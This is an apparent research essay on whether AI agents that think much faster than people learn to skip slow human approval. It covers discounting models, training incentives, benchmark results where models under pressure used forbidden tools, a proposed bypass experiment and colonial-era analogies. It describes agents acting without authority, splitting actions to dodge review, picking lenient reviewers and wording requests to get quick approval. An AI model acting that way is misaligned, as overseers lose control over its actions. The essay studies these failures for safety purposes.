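A fast agent also has more opportunity to become confident before it asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their game the person is the only source of information about what she wants, and that an agent with other sources might consult those and decide without her. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, build a model in which an agent can look for a missing fact in old records instead of asking. Each failed search lowers the chance that the next will succeed. If there is an even chance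 that the records contain the fact, and each search would find it half the time if it were there, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the chance falls to 17, 10 and 6 per cent. An agent at k = 1,000 could do a subjective week of such searches in ten minutes.

Researching the likely answer is a good way to spare a busy person a question about, say, the latest acceptable delivery date. Approval is different because the reviewer has authority as well as information. An agent that has worked out what she would almost certainly say still doesn't have her permission. But in the ask-or-act rule, the research just raises p, which makes acting more attractive. Greater speed can therefore discourage asking both by making the wait longer and by making the agent more confident.

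An agent that knows something the user doesn't may do better by acting without asking, even if she is perfectly rational and would answer without delay. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example about deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Running the matching code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running 1.0 code on version 2.0 has a payoff of -1, while running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer and has a payoff of -5.

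If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell whether she is approving old or new code. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result of running old code is a small loss. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. But an agent can't fit months of thinking about a request into two pages, so this reason for acting alone probably becomes more important as k rises.

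### Planning to ask and then not asking

So far the agent has discounted by the same percentage in each period. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that only this exponential form keeps preferences the same as time passes. Human discounting is closer to a hyperbolic curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the standard example that people will pay more to avoid a delay from today to tomorrow than to avoid a one-day delay a year from now.

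Suppose an agent knows that in a year it will be able to take some action. Acting without approval would be worth 60, after allowing for the risk. Waiting for approval would delay the action by three months but make it worth 100. The agent divides each value by 1 plus the number of months until it arrives.

| When the agent compares them | Act without approval | Ask, then act | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
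| A year beforehand | 60/13 = 4.6 | 100/16 = 6.3 | Ask |
| When the action becomes available | 60/1 = 60 | 100/4 = 25 | Act |

The agent's preference switches from asking to acting three and a half months before the action becomes available. If those months are subjective and k = 1,000, the whole sequence fits into a working day. At 8 a.m. the agent sincerely plans to ask for approval that afternoon. Its preference switches at about 2:15 p.m., and at 4:45 p.m. it acts without asking, although an answer would have taken only about two hours and ten minutes.

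This is worse than ordinary impatience because the operator gets no warning. If an exponential discounter will skip the reviewer in the afternoon, it already prefers to skip her in the morning, so an honest answer about its plans would reveal the problem. The hyperbolic agent could honestly say at 8 a.m. that it plans to wait for her, then come to prefer skipping her by the afternoon.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, borrow a distinction from economics between naive agents, which don't foresee such reversals, and sophisticated ones, which do. A sophisticated agent would want to bind its later self. At 8 a.m. it might ask the operator to lock the necessary passwords until the reviewer has answered. If it can edit its own goals, it might instead make its future choices follow the discounting it applies at the time of the edit. An edit at 8 a.m.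 would lock in the plan to ask, but an edit at a quarter to five would lock in the decision to act. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that the developers may have prevented the agent from changing its goals. That is a sensible precaution, but it would also rule out this repair.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always make an agent reverse its plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) simulated an agent choosing between a small reward available at every step and a larger one further away. At one steepness of the hyperbolic curve, the agent kept planning to take the small reward once more and then leave for the larger one, but never left. It stuck to its plans at every other steepness tested.

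A brain-like AGI might well inherit the human pattern of discounting. The evidence on language models is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a different sum some months later, and found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices and that the fit was better for larger models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models had no consistent pattern of the expected kind. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave a standard questionnaire to small Qwen models from Alibaba and measured discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. But their main model was erratic. When they gave it a deadline that only a six-month investment could meet, it chose a ten-year investment about half the time. Several leading commercial models almost always chose correctly.

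These studies stated delays in calendar time and used questions about money, not tasks that made an agent wait, so they can't establish whether a language-model agent discounts subjective time. If it did, the measured rates would be a serious problem. The questionnaire conventionally divides a reward by 1 plus a rate times the delay in days, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues put the human rate at about 0.013. If that rate applied to subjective time, the agent in the running example would stop asking at about k = 26, a speed that agents already on sale can reach. At a rate of 0.005, the upper limit of what they found in the models, it would stop at about k = 67. The 5 per cent a year used above is a much lower discount rate than either of these.

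### Valuing approval, or forbidding action without it

The rule assumes that the agent cares about approval only because it prevents harm. Designers could instead make it value approval for its own sake. Let asking be worth an extra amount A, which the agent counts as soon as it asks. The condition becomes

(1 − p)H + A > (1 − d)pV

At k = 10,000 with subjective discounting, the agent asks only if A, the extra value it gets for asking, is more than 0.27. Waiting can lose the agent at most the whole value of the action, so an A of 0.89 is enough at any speed. If the agent instead gets the extra value when approval arrives, it discounts that value too. A then has to be more than 0.43 at k = 10,000, and no realistic amount would be enough at k = 1,000,000. A designer who means to reward asking but rewards obtaining approval may build an agent that works as intended only while reviewers are quick.

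People seem to value approval for its own sake. Byrnes calls this drive "Approval Reward" and discusses it in *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to*, though he cautions that giving it to an AGI is not a definite solution. The agent would have to want approval from the right people, since an agent that likes approval in general could get it faster from other agents. The drive would also have to depend on real answers, because people can feel good just from imagining that someone would approve, and an agent that could do the same could skip the wait.

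*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent with five separate scores, for deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, caution and the task itself. Waiting for approval scores +1 on deference and acting without it scores −1. Deference is weighted so heavily that this difference exceeds anything the agent could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task by acting. The agent earns the deference score for choosing to wait, not for getting an answer, so a long delay doesn't reduce it. This guarantee requires an upper limit on the task score, because otherwise a valuable enough action could outweigh any fixed amount of deference.

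Nayebi's result for agents that act over many rounds is more fragile. It requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed 2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the largest total score possible in a round and γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to this one. As γ approaches 1, the required margin grows without limit, because a patient agent might accept a bad score now for many good rounds later. Raising the weight on deference doesn't help enough, since that weight is part of B_max. By his definitions the margin for deference is always less than 2 × B_max, so γ must be below a half, and the smallest of the three required margins means it must be below a ninth. An agent that discounts by 5 per cent per calendar year and plays one round a day has a γ of about 0.9999. It might still defer, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because of the same patience that makes an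 agent willing to wait under the ask-or-act rule.

The alternative is to forbid unapproved action outright, so that the agent can't choose to act without approval to avoid the delay. Someone must then specify which actions need approval, in terms that the agent can't get around by splitting an action into harmless-looking parts, and something must enforce the rule. In *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, summarises Ryan Carey's reply to the off-switch game. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands even if their designers got most of the agent wrong, as long as one small, verified module works. The off-switch game's guarantee depends on much more being right, including the agent's whole set of beliefs about what people might want.

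For approvals, such a module could be a program that holds the password to a payment system and releases money only after a reviewer signs. If the module works and the agent has no other way to pay, no unsigned payment would go through, regardless of the agent's discounting or confidence.

A ban stops the agent from acting without approval but doesn't give it a reason to ask. At k = 1,000,000 with subjective discounting, an approved action eight hours away is worth almost nothing to the agent, so even the tiny effort of writing the request would make it drop the task. It could obey the ban and still prefer any work that needs no approval.

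## Whether fast agents learn to avoid slow reviewers

A bypass happens when an agent acts without a required approval, or when someone sets it up so that it never has to ask. A slow reviewer could lead to a bypass in three ways. The agent may reason, as the ask-or-act rule allows, that the drawbacks of asking outweigh the benefits. Training may have rewarded it for asking less, so that it skips the check-in out of habit. Or its users may tire of the requests and choose a tool or setting that asks less often.

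Fixing one of these may not fix the others. For example, pausing the agent can shorten the wait recorded during training, but it doesn't make users more patient.

### How training can reward asking less

Suppose an agent in training can take an action that has a 95 per cent chance of being good. A good action earns 1 and a harmful one does 5 units of damage, but the training environment notices only half of the harms and penalises only those. The training algorithm discounts by 0.999 per step, so a reward loses a thousandth of its value for each step before it arrives. A step here is one entry in the training record, such as an action and its result. If the agent acts at once, its average return is

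0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.825

If it asks, a reliable reviewer stops the harmful actions and approves the good ones after a wait of n steps, which returns

0.95 × 0.999ⁿ

Whether fast agents learn to avoid slow reviewers depends on how the training record represents the wait, and developers may choose that representation without thinking about approval.

| How the record shows the wait | Steps | Return from asking | Return from acting | Training favours |
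|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one answer | 1 | 0.949 | 0.825 | Asking |
| A check every minute for two hours | 120 | 0.843 | 0.825 | Asking, narrowly |
| A check every minute for eight hours | 480 | 0.588 | 0.825 | Acting |
| An agent that keeps running for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.349 | 0.825 | Acting |

The break-even point is about 141 steps. Acting is worth 0.70 once every harm is counted, so an owner who doesn't mind the delay should want the agent to ask in all four cases.

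The example has two mistakes. It misses harms and it records the wait as too many steps, and the second mistake does more damage. If the wait counts as one step, asking has the higher return even when the environment detects only one harm in 260. If the wait counts as 1,000 steps, detecting every harm only lowers the return from acting to 0.70, which is still twice the return from asking. A developer who can fix only one of these mistakes should record the wait in fewer steps.

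Removing the discount would also solve the problem in this example, because asking would then return 0.95 however long the wait. But training runs usually have a time limit. If the answer arrives after the limit, the agent earns nothing for asking, so acting without asking again has the higher return.

Some algorithms maximise the average reward per step instead of discounting future rewards. If each job takes 100 steps of work, acting without approval earns 0.825 over 100 steps, while asking first earns 0.95 over 100 steps plus the wait. Asking therefore gives a lower average reward once the wait exceeds 15 steps. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) proves that this kind of learner does at least as well if it breaks off a long course of action whenever another looks better. For an agent waiting for approval, the option that looks better might be a different job, which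 would be harmless, or the unapproved action.

These incentives affect only behaviour that the agent tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured how readily language models abandon a familiar action when it fails, both before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. Training generally moved the models towards the best policy, making them switch more where switching increased reward and less where it didn't. But when their initial training text contained few examples of switching, reinforcement learning made switching even rarer. By the same reasoning, a model that rarely tries a bypass may never learn that it increases reward, and one that rarely asks may stop asking even where asking returns 0.949.

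Training can also change how an agent asks for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop that starts when a tired reviewer approves things quickly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Discounting would strengthen this effect. In the example above, a request answered in 10 steps returns 0.941, while one that takes a careful reviewer 100 steps returns 0.860. An agent could learn to write requests that get quick answers, and so avoid careful review while complying with every approval rule. The paper presents this as a possible failure and doesn't measure it in a trained agent.

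### Why safe interruptibility doesn't cover slow approval

A well-known result in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) seems to offer a way to keep agents from learning to avoid human control. The paper illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner still considers the outdoor job more important.

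Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that, after any number of interruptions, learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the best action available next, even if a person then forces the agent to do something else. Forced actions therefore don't distort its estimates. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that the agent really takes next. If a person keeps stopping the agent in some place, Sarsa gives that place a low value, and the agent learns to avoid it. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, and they repair Sarsa by having it learn from the action it would have chosen. The proofs require interruptions to fail sometimes, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, so that the agent keeps exploring.

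*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) leaves open whether its result extends to policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists policy gradient, a type of policy search, as not safely interruptible without modification. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, so these models are not safely interruptible by default.

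Even Q-learning wouldn't keep an agent from learning to avoid a slow reviewer. An interruption, as Orseau and Armstrong define it, overrides the agent's choice without changing the task's rewards, but a review delay changes the reward that follows from asking. In the training example, Q-learning would start from the value of the approved action, multiply by 0.999 for each of the 1,000 steps spent waiting, and get 0.349. It would then choose to act without asking, which would be the correct choice for the problem as the training record defined it. If the agent could also act while its request was pending, Q-learning would include that among the available next actions.

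A designer might try to apply the safe interruptibility theorem to the wait by treating the whole review as an interruption. The agent would then ignore the delay, but it would also ignore the reviewer's contribution, because it would value the moment after its request as if it were free to proceed. Safe interruptibility aims for an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. That is enough for a stop button, because a person presses it, but a check-in starts only if the agent asks, so the agent needs a reason to ask.

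Orseau and Armstrong mention a harder case, in which the agent knows in advance that someone will interrupt it, say for an hour at two every morning. They want such an agent to prepare its work for the interruption without resisting it, and they think this may need a completely different solution. This case is closer to waiting for approval, because an agent that is about to ask for approval also knows that a wait is coming.

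### What each kind of agent would learn

A language-model agent learns about reviewers mainly from whatever stands in for them during training. If a simulated reviewer replies in the next entry of the record, as in the one-step case, the model learns that asking causes little delay, even if its human reviewers later turn out to be slow. Slow answers after release normally don't change this, because the model has stopped learning.

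An agent that keeps notes between sessions could record that a certain reviewer takes two days and plan accordingly. Developers could also train the next model on logs of real sessions, which would include long waits. Even without learning from past delays, a model can react to a delay within a single session if it can predict the delay. The approval system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sends the agent an estimated waiting time along with the notice that its action needs confirmation. The agent can use this estimate to plan other work, but it could also use it to decide that asking isn't worth the wait.

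A brain-like AGI would keep learning from its reviewers, though we can only infer what it would learn. Suppose one reviewer answers in ten minutes and another takes two hours. If the AGI thinks 1,000 times faster than people, the subjective waits are about a week and about twelve weeks. It would probably come to prefer the faster reviewer, much as office workers learn which manager to email, and it might begin to frame its requests so that they go to her.

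Timing could also strengthen an aversion to asking for approval. Learning from reward generally works best when the reward comes soon after the action. If an AGI keeps running after it makes a request, the wait starts immediately, but the approved result comes subjective weeks later. Pausing the AGI during the wait would remove this subjective delay.

Language models and brain-like AGIs would also need different tests. Every copy of a language model gets the same tendency to avoid slow reviewers from training, so its developer can test for it before release. A brain-like AGI might pass that test and then develop an aversion to one slow reviewer six months later, while an identical copy in a better-staffed office does not.

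### People who switch approval off

The best evidence that approvals are disappearing is about users' behaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before running commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns these checks off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that lets commands run without a prompt. The rules tend to be broad. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow any command and another 43 per cent who allow a programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

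People also grant more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 previous sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Some of that gap may arise because people who dislike autonomous agents stop using them long before their 750th session.

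Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent at today's speeds, but at k = 1,000 an agent does a forty-hour week of thinking in 2.4 minutes, so a person who looked away to answer the phone could miss the moment to step in.

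Neither source establishes that people turn approvals off because of delay. A prompt takes attention even when the user answers it in a second, and most prompts seem to be of little use. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. So they don't object to every request for a decision, and the prompts they turn off are mainly ones they nearly always approve.

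Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad. The counts of settings and sessions are still hard to dismiss, and Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports its view that people click through prompts without reading them.

Speed will probably matter more later, even if it isn't the main complaint now. Claude Code's median work step takes about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder. If the agent worked ten times faster, each step would take about 4.5 seconds, and a user who wanted to approve every step would have almost no time for anything else. Waits also add up. If the agent sends a hundred approval prompts a day and each waits two minutes because the user is reading something else, the agent is stopped for three hours and twenty minutes.

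Users' choices can also affect what later models learn. If developers train on logs from sessions that required no approval, those logs contain few examples of an agent asking for approval and then succeeding. The findings of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* suggest that reinforcement learning could then make asking even rarer.

### Agents under deadline pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large test of whether agents reason their way into bypassing review, though it tests the use of forbidden tools. It has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself. In each one, an agent gets a job and two simulated tools that could finish it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain what harm it would do.

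The safe tool always fails with a server error message. If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people, with up to twelve turns after each. Sehwag and colleagues ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure, including time, money, scarce resources and threats to the agent's survival. A model's score is the share of runs in which it used the forbidden tool at any point.

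| Model | Before any pressure | All kinds of pressure | Time pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

Time pressure was about as effective as the other kinds, averaging 46.4 per cent, compared with 42.8 to 49.0 per cent for the others. But as the deadline moves from over six months away to under an hour, the messages also describe worse consequences of delay, greater urgency, extra resources, and progress checks as often as every second. The published scores don't separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of these other changes.

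The increase from 18.6 per cent may also be partly due to agents under pressure having more chances to fail, since the baseline covers only the first 12 turns and a full run can last 156. Averaged across models and kinds of pressure, 58 per cent of the eventual failures had happened by the first and mildest message. A steadily approaching deadline can't explain those early failures, though GPT-4o gave in more gradually.

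In *PropensityBench*, waiting never helps the agent because the safe tool never works, whereas a slow reviewer does eventually answer. The results therefore apply most directly to an agent that expects its answer to come after the deadline, and less to one that only has to wait.

The models didn't break the rules mainly out of ignorance. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them directly, the models said in more than 99 per cent of cases that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool. Those that used it anyway most often explained that the task required it. Some argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, reasoning with the same form as the ask-or-act rule. These explanations may not reflect what caused the choice. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, the average score rose to 64.2 per cent, although the warnings stayed the same. Giving an approval system's emergency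 override a bland name like "fast release" may therefore make agents more likely to use it.

A later paper, *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026), examines pressure that builds up without anyone urging haste. It uses the term "temporal exhaustion" for a time limit or step budget that leaves too little room to complete the required checks. In a preliminary test, agents planning trips under a list of constraints broke more of them when the task was stretched beyond 50 steps or when the tools were made unreliable. This suggests that an agent waiting for approval could follow its instructions less reliably as its transcript fills with "still pending" entries, even if it has no deadline.

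Jiang and Tang's main tests make a rule conflict with the goal. In one, the rules forbid flights but the user has to arrive by a time that only a flight could meet, so the agent should refuse. This test doesn't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of a task that the agent can't complete within the rules. Jiang and Tang report that models with stronger reasoning broke the rules sooner because they wrote justifications for doing so. They suggest keeping signs of pressure away from the part of the system that makes decisions. In an approval system, that could mean hiding the deadline and the length of the queue from whatever decides whether an action needs approval.

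Repeated pressure can also lead an agent that complies at first to stop complying. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) ran simulated economic tasks over 30 periods with rising performance targets. Some agents began to break limits they had respected earlier, while others complied throughout. Because the pressure came from targets, this is only indirect evidence about how agents respond to waiting for approval.

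*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents cases in 2026 where deployed agents exceeded their authority, but no one has shown that slow approval contributed to them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary how long approval takes and then count how often agents bypass it. Several come close:

- *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives each model 100 retail cases, each once with an approval and once with a rejection, and also varies how the approval is worded.
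- *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) withdraws permission while the agent is working. Without any signal of the change, every model mostly went on to complete the task without authority, and they did so less often when they got a notice or could check.
- *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents stop when a server displays a notice refusing them access.

In all of these, the experimenters vary the reviewer's answer or the agent's knowledge of it, but not the waiting time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms record how long approvals take and, for agents that hand over to a person only when needed, what the agent does during the delay. Those are the right measurements, but an observational record would not separate the effect of delay from other differences between quick and slow requests. For example, reviewers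 probably take longest over the riskiest actions.

An experiment could start from the retail cases, which already contain approval points. It would add a working shortcut, such as a second password that the agent can find but is forbidden to use. The reviewer would always answer eventually, so that waiting is rewarded. The experiment would vary the stated length of the wait and the number of entries the wait leaves in the transcript.

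| | Stated wait of 8 minutes | Stated wait of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 entry in the transcript | Baseline | Effect of the stated time alone |
| 480 entries in the transcript | Effect of the entries alone | Both together |

If models imitate impatient people, the stated time should affect their behavior even with a single entry. If long transcripts make them less likely to follow the rules, the number of entries should affect their behavior even when the wait is short. The experimenter would then repeat all four conditions with a deadline well after the answer arrives, and again with one before it, to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of missing a deadline.

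A further control would replace the wait for a reviewer with an equally long wait for a program to compile, with a similar forbidden shortcut available. If the agent takes the shortcut equally often in both cases, it is avoiding delay in general, and faster reviewers would solve only part of the problem.

Counting how often the agent uses the shortcut would miss subtler kinds of avoidance. The experimenter should also record whether the agent asks for approval at all, whether it splits an action into pieces that need no approval, and whether it starts to favour jobs that don't involve the reviewer. If the agent can choose between two authorised reviewers, the experimenter should record whether it picks the faster one, and whether it still does when the slower one is the expert. Picking the faster reviewer breaks no rule, so it might appear long before the agent bypasses review outright.

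The test would be quick to run on language-model agents, because the program can write an eight-hour gap into the transcript and call the model at once. For a brain-like AGI that ran continuously, the test would have to include the real delay. Distinguishing a bypass rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent would take about 435 runs per condition by the usual statistical standards, or 1,740 for the four conditions in the table.

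This would measure how existing models react to a delay, but finding out whether agents learn to avoid slow reviewers would require training them. Several copies of one open model would be trained with the same reinforcement learning, using the rewards and discount from the training example. Reviews would take one entry for half the copies and 480 for the other half. Every copy would then face the same eight-minute review. Based on that example, the first group should ask and the second should act, because a 480-entry wait reduces the return for asking to 0.588. This prediction could fail if the model almost never tried the shortcut during training, so the experimenter should first check how often it does.

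## What people did when approval took months

No experiment has varied how long AI agents wait for approval, but people have worked with delays as long as those a fast agent would subjectively experience. In the eighteenth century, ships took an average of 245 days to sail from the Netherlands to Batavia (now Jakarta), the Dutch headquarters in Asia, and 237 days to sail back. An official in Batavia who sent his directors a question could expect an answer in about 16 months at the earliest.

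| Setting | Question and answer take | Equivalent clock wait at k = 10 | Equivalent clock wait at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch officials in Batavia | 482 days | 48 days | 12 hours |
| Spanish officials overseas | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 weeks | 9 to 18 hours |
| Astronauts in a space-station study | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| A crew at Mars, at its farthest from Earth | 44 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 2.6 seconds |

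The colonial officials were in roughly the same position as an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster than people (k = 1,000) and waits overnight for approval. The astronauts' delay matches what an agent at k = 10 experiences when a person takes ten seconds to click "approve". Ordinary agents already reach that speed.

These people's behavior is the closest available evidence about a brain-like AGI, which would learn somewhat as they did and would keep thinking while it waited. It is much weaker evidence about language-model agents, which normally don't run while they wait.

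### The East India companies

The directors of the English East India Company, chartered by the Crown in 1600, sent ships from London to warehouses in Asia, where resident merchants, called factors, had goods ready. Captains were supposed to load and come home, but in practice they were out of reach for years. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, Erikson and Bearman (2006) reconstructed more than 4,500 voyages from logs, ledgers and letters. They put the ships six to eight months away from any central authority, so years could pass between a report of misconduct and a punishment. The directors also depended on their employees for news, since ships' officers carried home the factors' market reports.

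The company allowed officers some cargo space for their own goods. By 1680 it had stopped trading between Asian ports and left that business to individuals, so a captain could make more money from his allowance by calling at more ports. Some lingered until they had missed the season for rounding the Cape of Good Hope, which gave them another year of trading at the company's expense. The company leased its ships and had to pay their owners for delays, and these charges may have reached 36 per cent of a season's profits.

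Captains didn't record their private trading in the company's books, so Erikson and Bearman looked for voyages that stayed in Asia longer than the season's average and returned to a port they had already visited. By that measure, 288 of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, or 27 per cent, involved private trading. The share was 18 per cent for captains who had previously seen one of the relevant regions and 66 per cent for those who had seen at least four. This might mean that captains learned from experience how to exploit the distance, but a captain who had traded privately before would also have seen more regions. The share for complete newcomers was 26 per cent, perhaps because many missed the season by mistake.

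These captains knew what London would say and had no intention of asking. Their behaviour is therefore good evidence about how people act when enforcement is slow, but poor evidence that slow approval makes people impatient. A brain-like AGI at k = 1,000 whose operator reads the logs the next morning would have a similar subjective gap between an action and its consequences.

The company's first remedies were oaths and bonds. Edward Barlow, a first mate in 1682, wrote that the directors didn't trust the oath and also demanded a bond of hundreds of pounds. He left it to people's consciences how well they had kept the oath, and he later became a private trader himself. The company also paid bonuses to captains who returned on time. But shipowners could sell captaincies, and captaincies could even be inherited, so the company had little say over who commanded its ships until it reformed the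 system in the 1780s. By then it also had territory and far more resources in India, and growing competition had made private trade less profitable.

The company also got around rules that applied to itself. It owed extra fees for crews above 100, and the crew size it reported most often was 99, even for ships that could not have sailed with so few. Ships over 500 tons had to carry a chaplain, so it reported some at 499. A standing permission with a numerical limit is likely to produce a cluster of actions just below the limit.

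Even so, Erikson and Bearman conclude that the captains' disobedience helped the company in the long run. They mapped the network of ports linked by the company's voyages, then compared the effect of removing the private traders' voyages with that of removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations. Without the private traders' voyages, the network splits in two in 1712, 1720 and 1728. In every period, it holds together better without the comparison voyages than without the private traders'. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find ports new to the company. Their routes gave the company price information from more markets, and alternative suppliers when one failed.

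In *Between monopoly and free trade*, Erikson (2014) traces the company's success to its policy of letting employees trade for themselves. The directors don't seem to have seen it that way. Erikson and Bearman point out that the directors spent more than a century trying to stop captains from delaying ships, so the benefit was an accident. It also depended on what the captains wanted. A captain looking for profit had to find places where people would buy and sell, and a trading company needed to know about those places. An AI agent's unapproved actions would be useful in the same way only if the agent's private aims led it to things its owner needed.

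The Dutch company tried to move authority closer to its employees instead. According to *The East Indies*, its charter delegated the power to appoint governors, build forts, sign treaties and wage war. A governor-general and council in Batavia coordinated the other settlements, and the directors seldom wrote to an outpost except through them. Requests had less far to travel, but the officials who reviewed them had interests of their own. Drawing on the sociologist Julia Adams, Erikson and Bearman describe officials in Batavia who protected their income, took a share of the profits and failed to open direct trade with China. Dutch controls had worked partly because dishonest employees had trouble getting their profits to Europe. Adams found that the controls broke down as the English company gave employees in Asia more ways to send money home.

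Closer supervision did work in some conditions. *Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) examined desertion using records of more than half a million Dutch East India Company seafarers. Monitoring reduced desertion while the company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command. When the company put private trade first, social bonds among the men did more to prevent desertion. By analogy, watching an AI agent more closely may achieve less once its owner has openly let it pursue its own aims.

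Distance also let small evasions grow into commitments that nobody in London had chosen. In a standard account of how British rule in India began, English merchants living there drew the company and then the government into local politics by trying to avoid taxes, and neither could get out again. A Dutch governor who went to war under the charter, by contrast, might not have exceeded his authority. Directors could learn of a war months later either because they had given a governor wide permission or because they supervised him slowly, but only in the second case did he bypass their approval.

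### Obeying without complying

Spain governed much of the Americas and the Philippines through officials who also waited a year or two for a reply. They had a recognised formula for departing from an order, "obedezco pero no cumplo", or "I obey but do not comply". In *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, translated from a 1960 article, Phelan (2018) traces the formula to the Roman law principle that a ruler cannot will an injustice, so if an order would cause one, the ruler must have lacked some information.

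In this formula, "I obey" meant that the official accepted the king's right to give the order, and "I do not comply" meant that he took personal responsibility for suspending it until the king knew the facts. The law allowed senior officials to do this if carrying out the order might cause injustice or serious social conflict. They had to justify themselves immediately to the Council of the Indies, the body in Spain that ran the colonies for the king, which could then repeat or amend the order. An official who suspended an order therefore made a written objection, with his name and reasons, that his superiors had to answer.

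Phelan's main example is Mexico. An epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the Indigenous population, and the colony still relied on the survivors' forced labour for its food. In 1601 and 1609 the Crown ordered drastic cuts in that labour. The viceroys and the high court in Mexico accepted the humanitarian case but expected famine in the cities, so they invoked the formula and suspended the orders. They may have been right about the famine. Still, leaving things unchanged while a review is pending can also cause harm. In this case, the people the Crown was trying to protect went on working as before, and they had no part in the decision.

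The formula also had a loophole. If the Council repeated its order, the official could suspend it again and hope that nobody would pursue the matter. Two rounds could take up to four years.

Several things limited the abuse. An official who used the formula carelessly risked a reprimand, demotion, dismissal or prison. Judges, treasury officers and bishops wrote to the Council separately, so he couldn't control what it heard. The Crown kept these channels open because it distrusted its own representatives. When he left office, he faced a public judicial inquiry, the *residencia*, at which anyone could bring charges. The Council could also send an inspector in the middle of his term to investigate him in secret, a procedure called the *visita*. The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru, compared both inquiries to gusts of wind in the street that raise dust and make people cover their heads.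 Superiors in Spain often reversed the sentences, which suggests that either the judges were biased or the defendants were well connected.

Phelan explains the gap between law and practice with a theory that Andrew Gunder Frank developed from Soviet industry, in which superiors issue more demands than anyone can meet at once and later enforce only some of them. The Council sent the same decree to the Philippines and Mexico despite their very different conditions, so officials had to guess which orders it really cared about. Many ruined their careers by guessing wrong. A brain-like AGI with inconsistent instructions would have to make similar guesses, and if its reviewer was slow, it could act on a wrong guess for subjective months before anyone corrected it.

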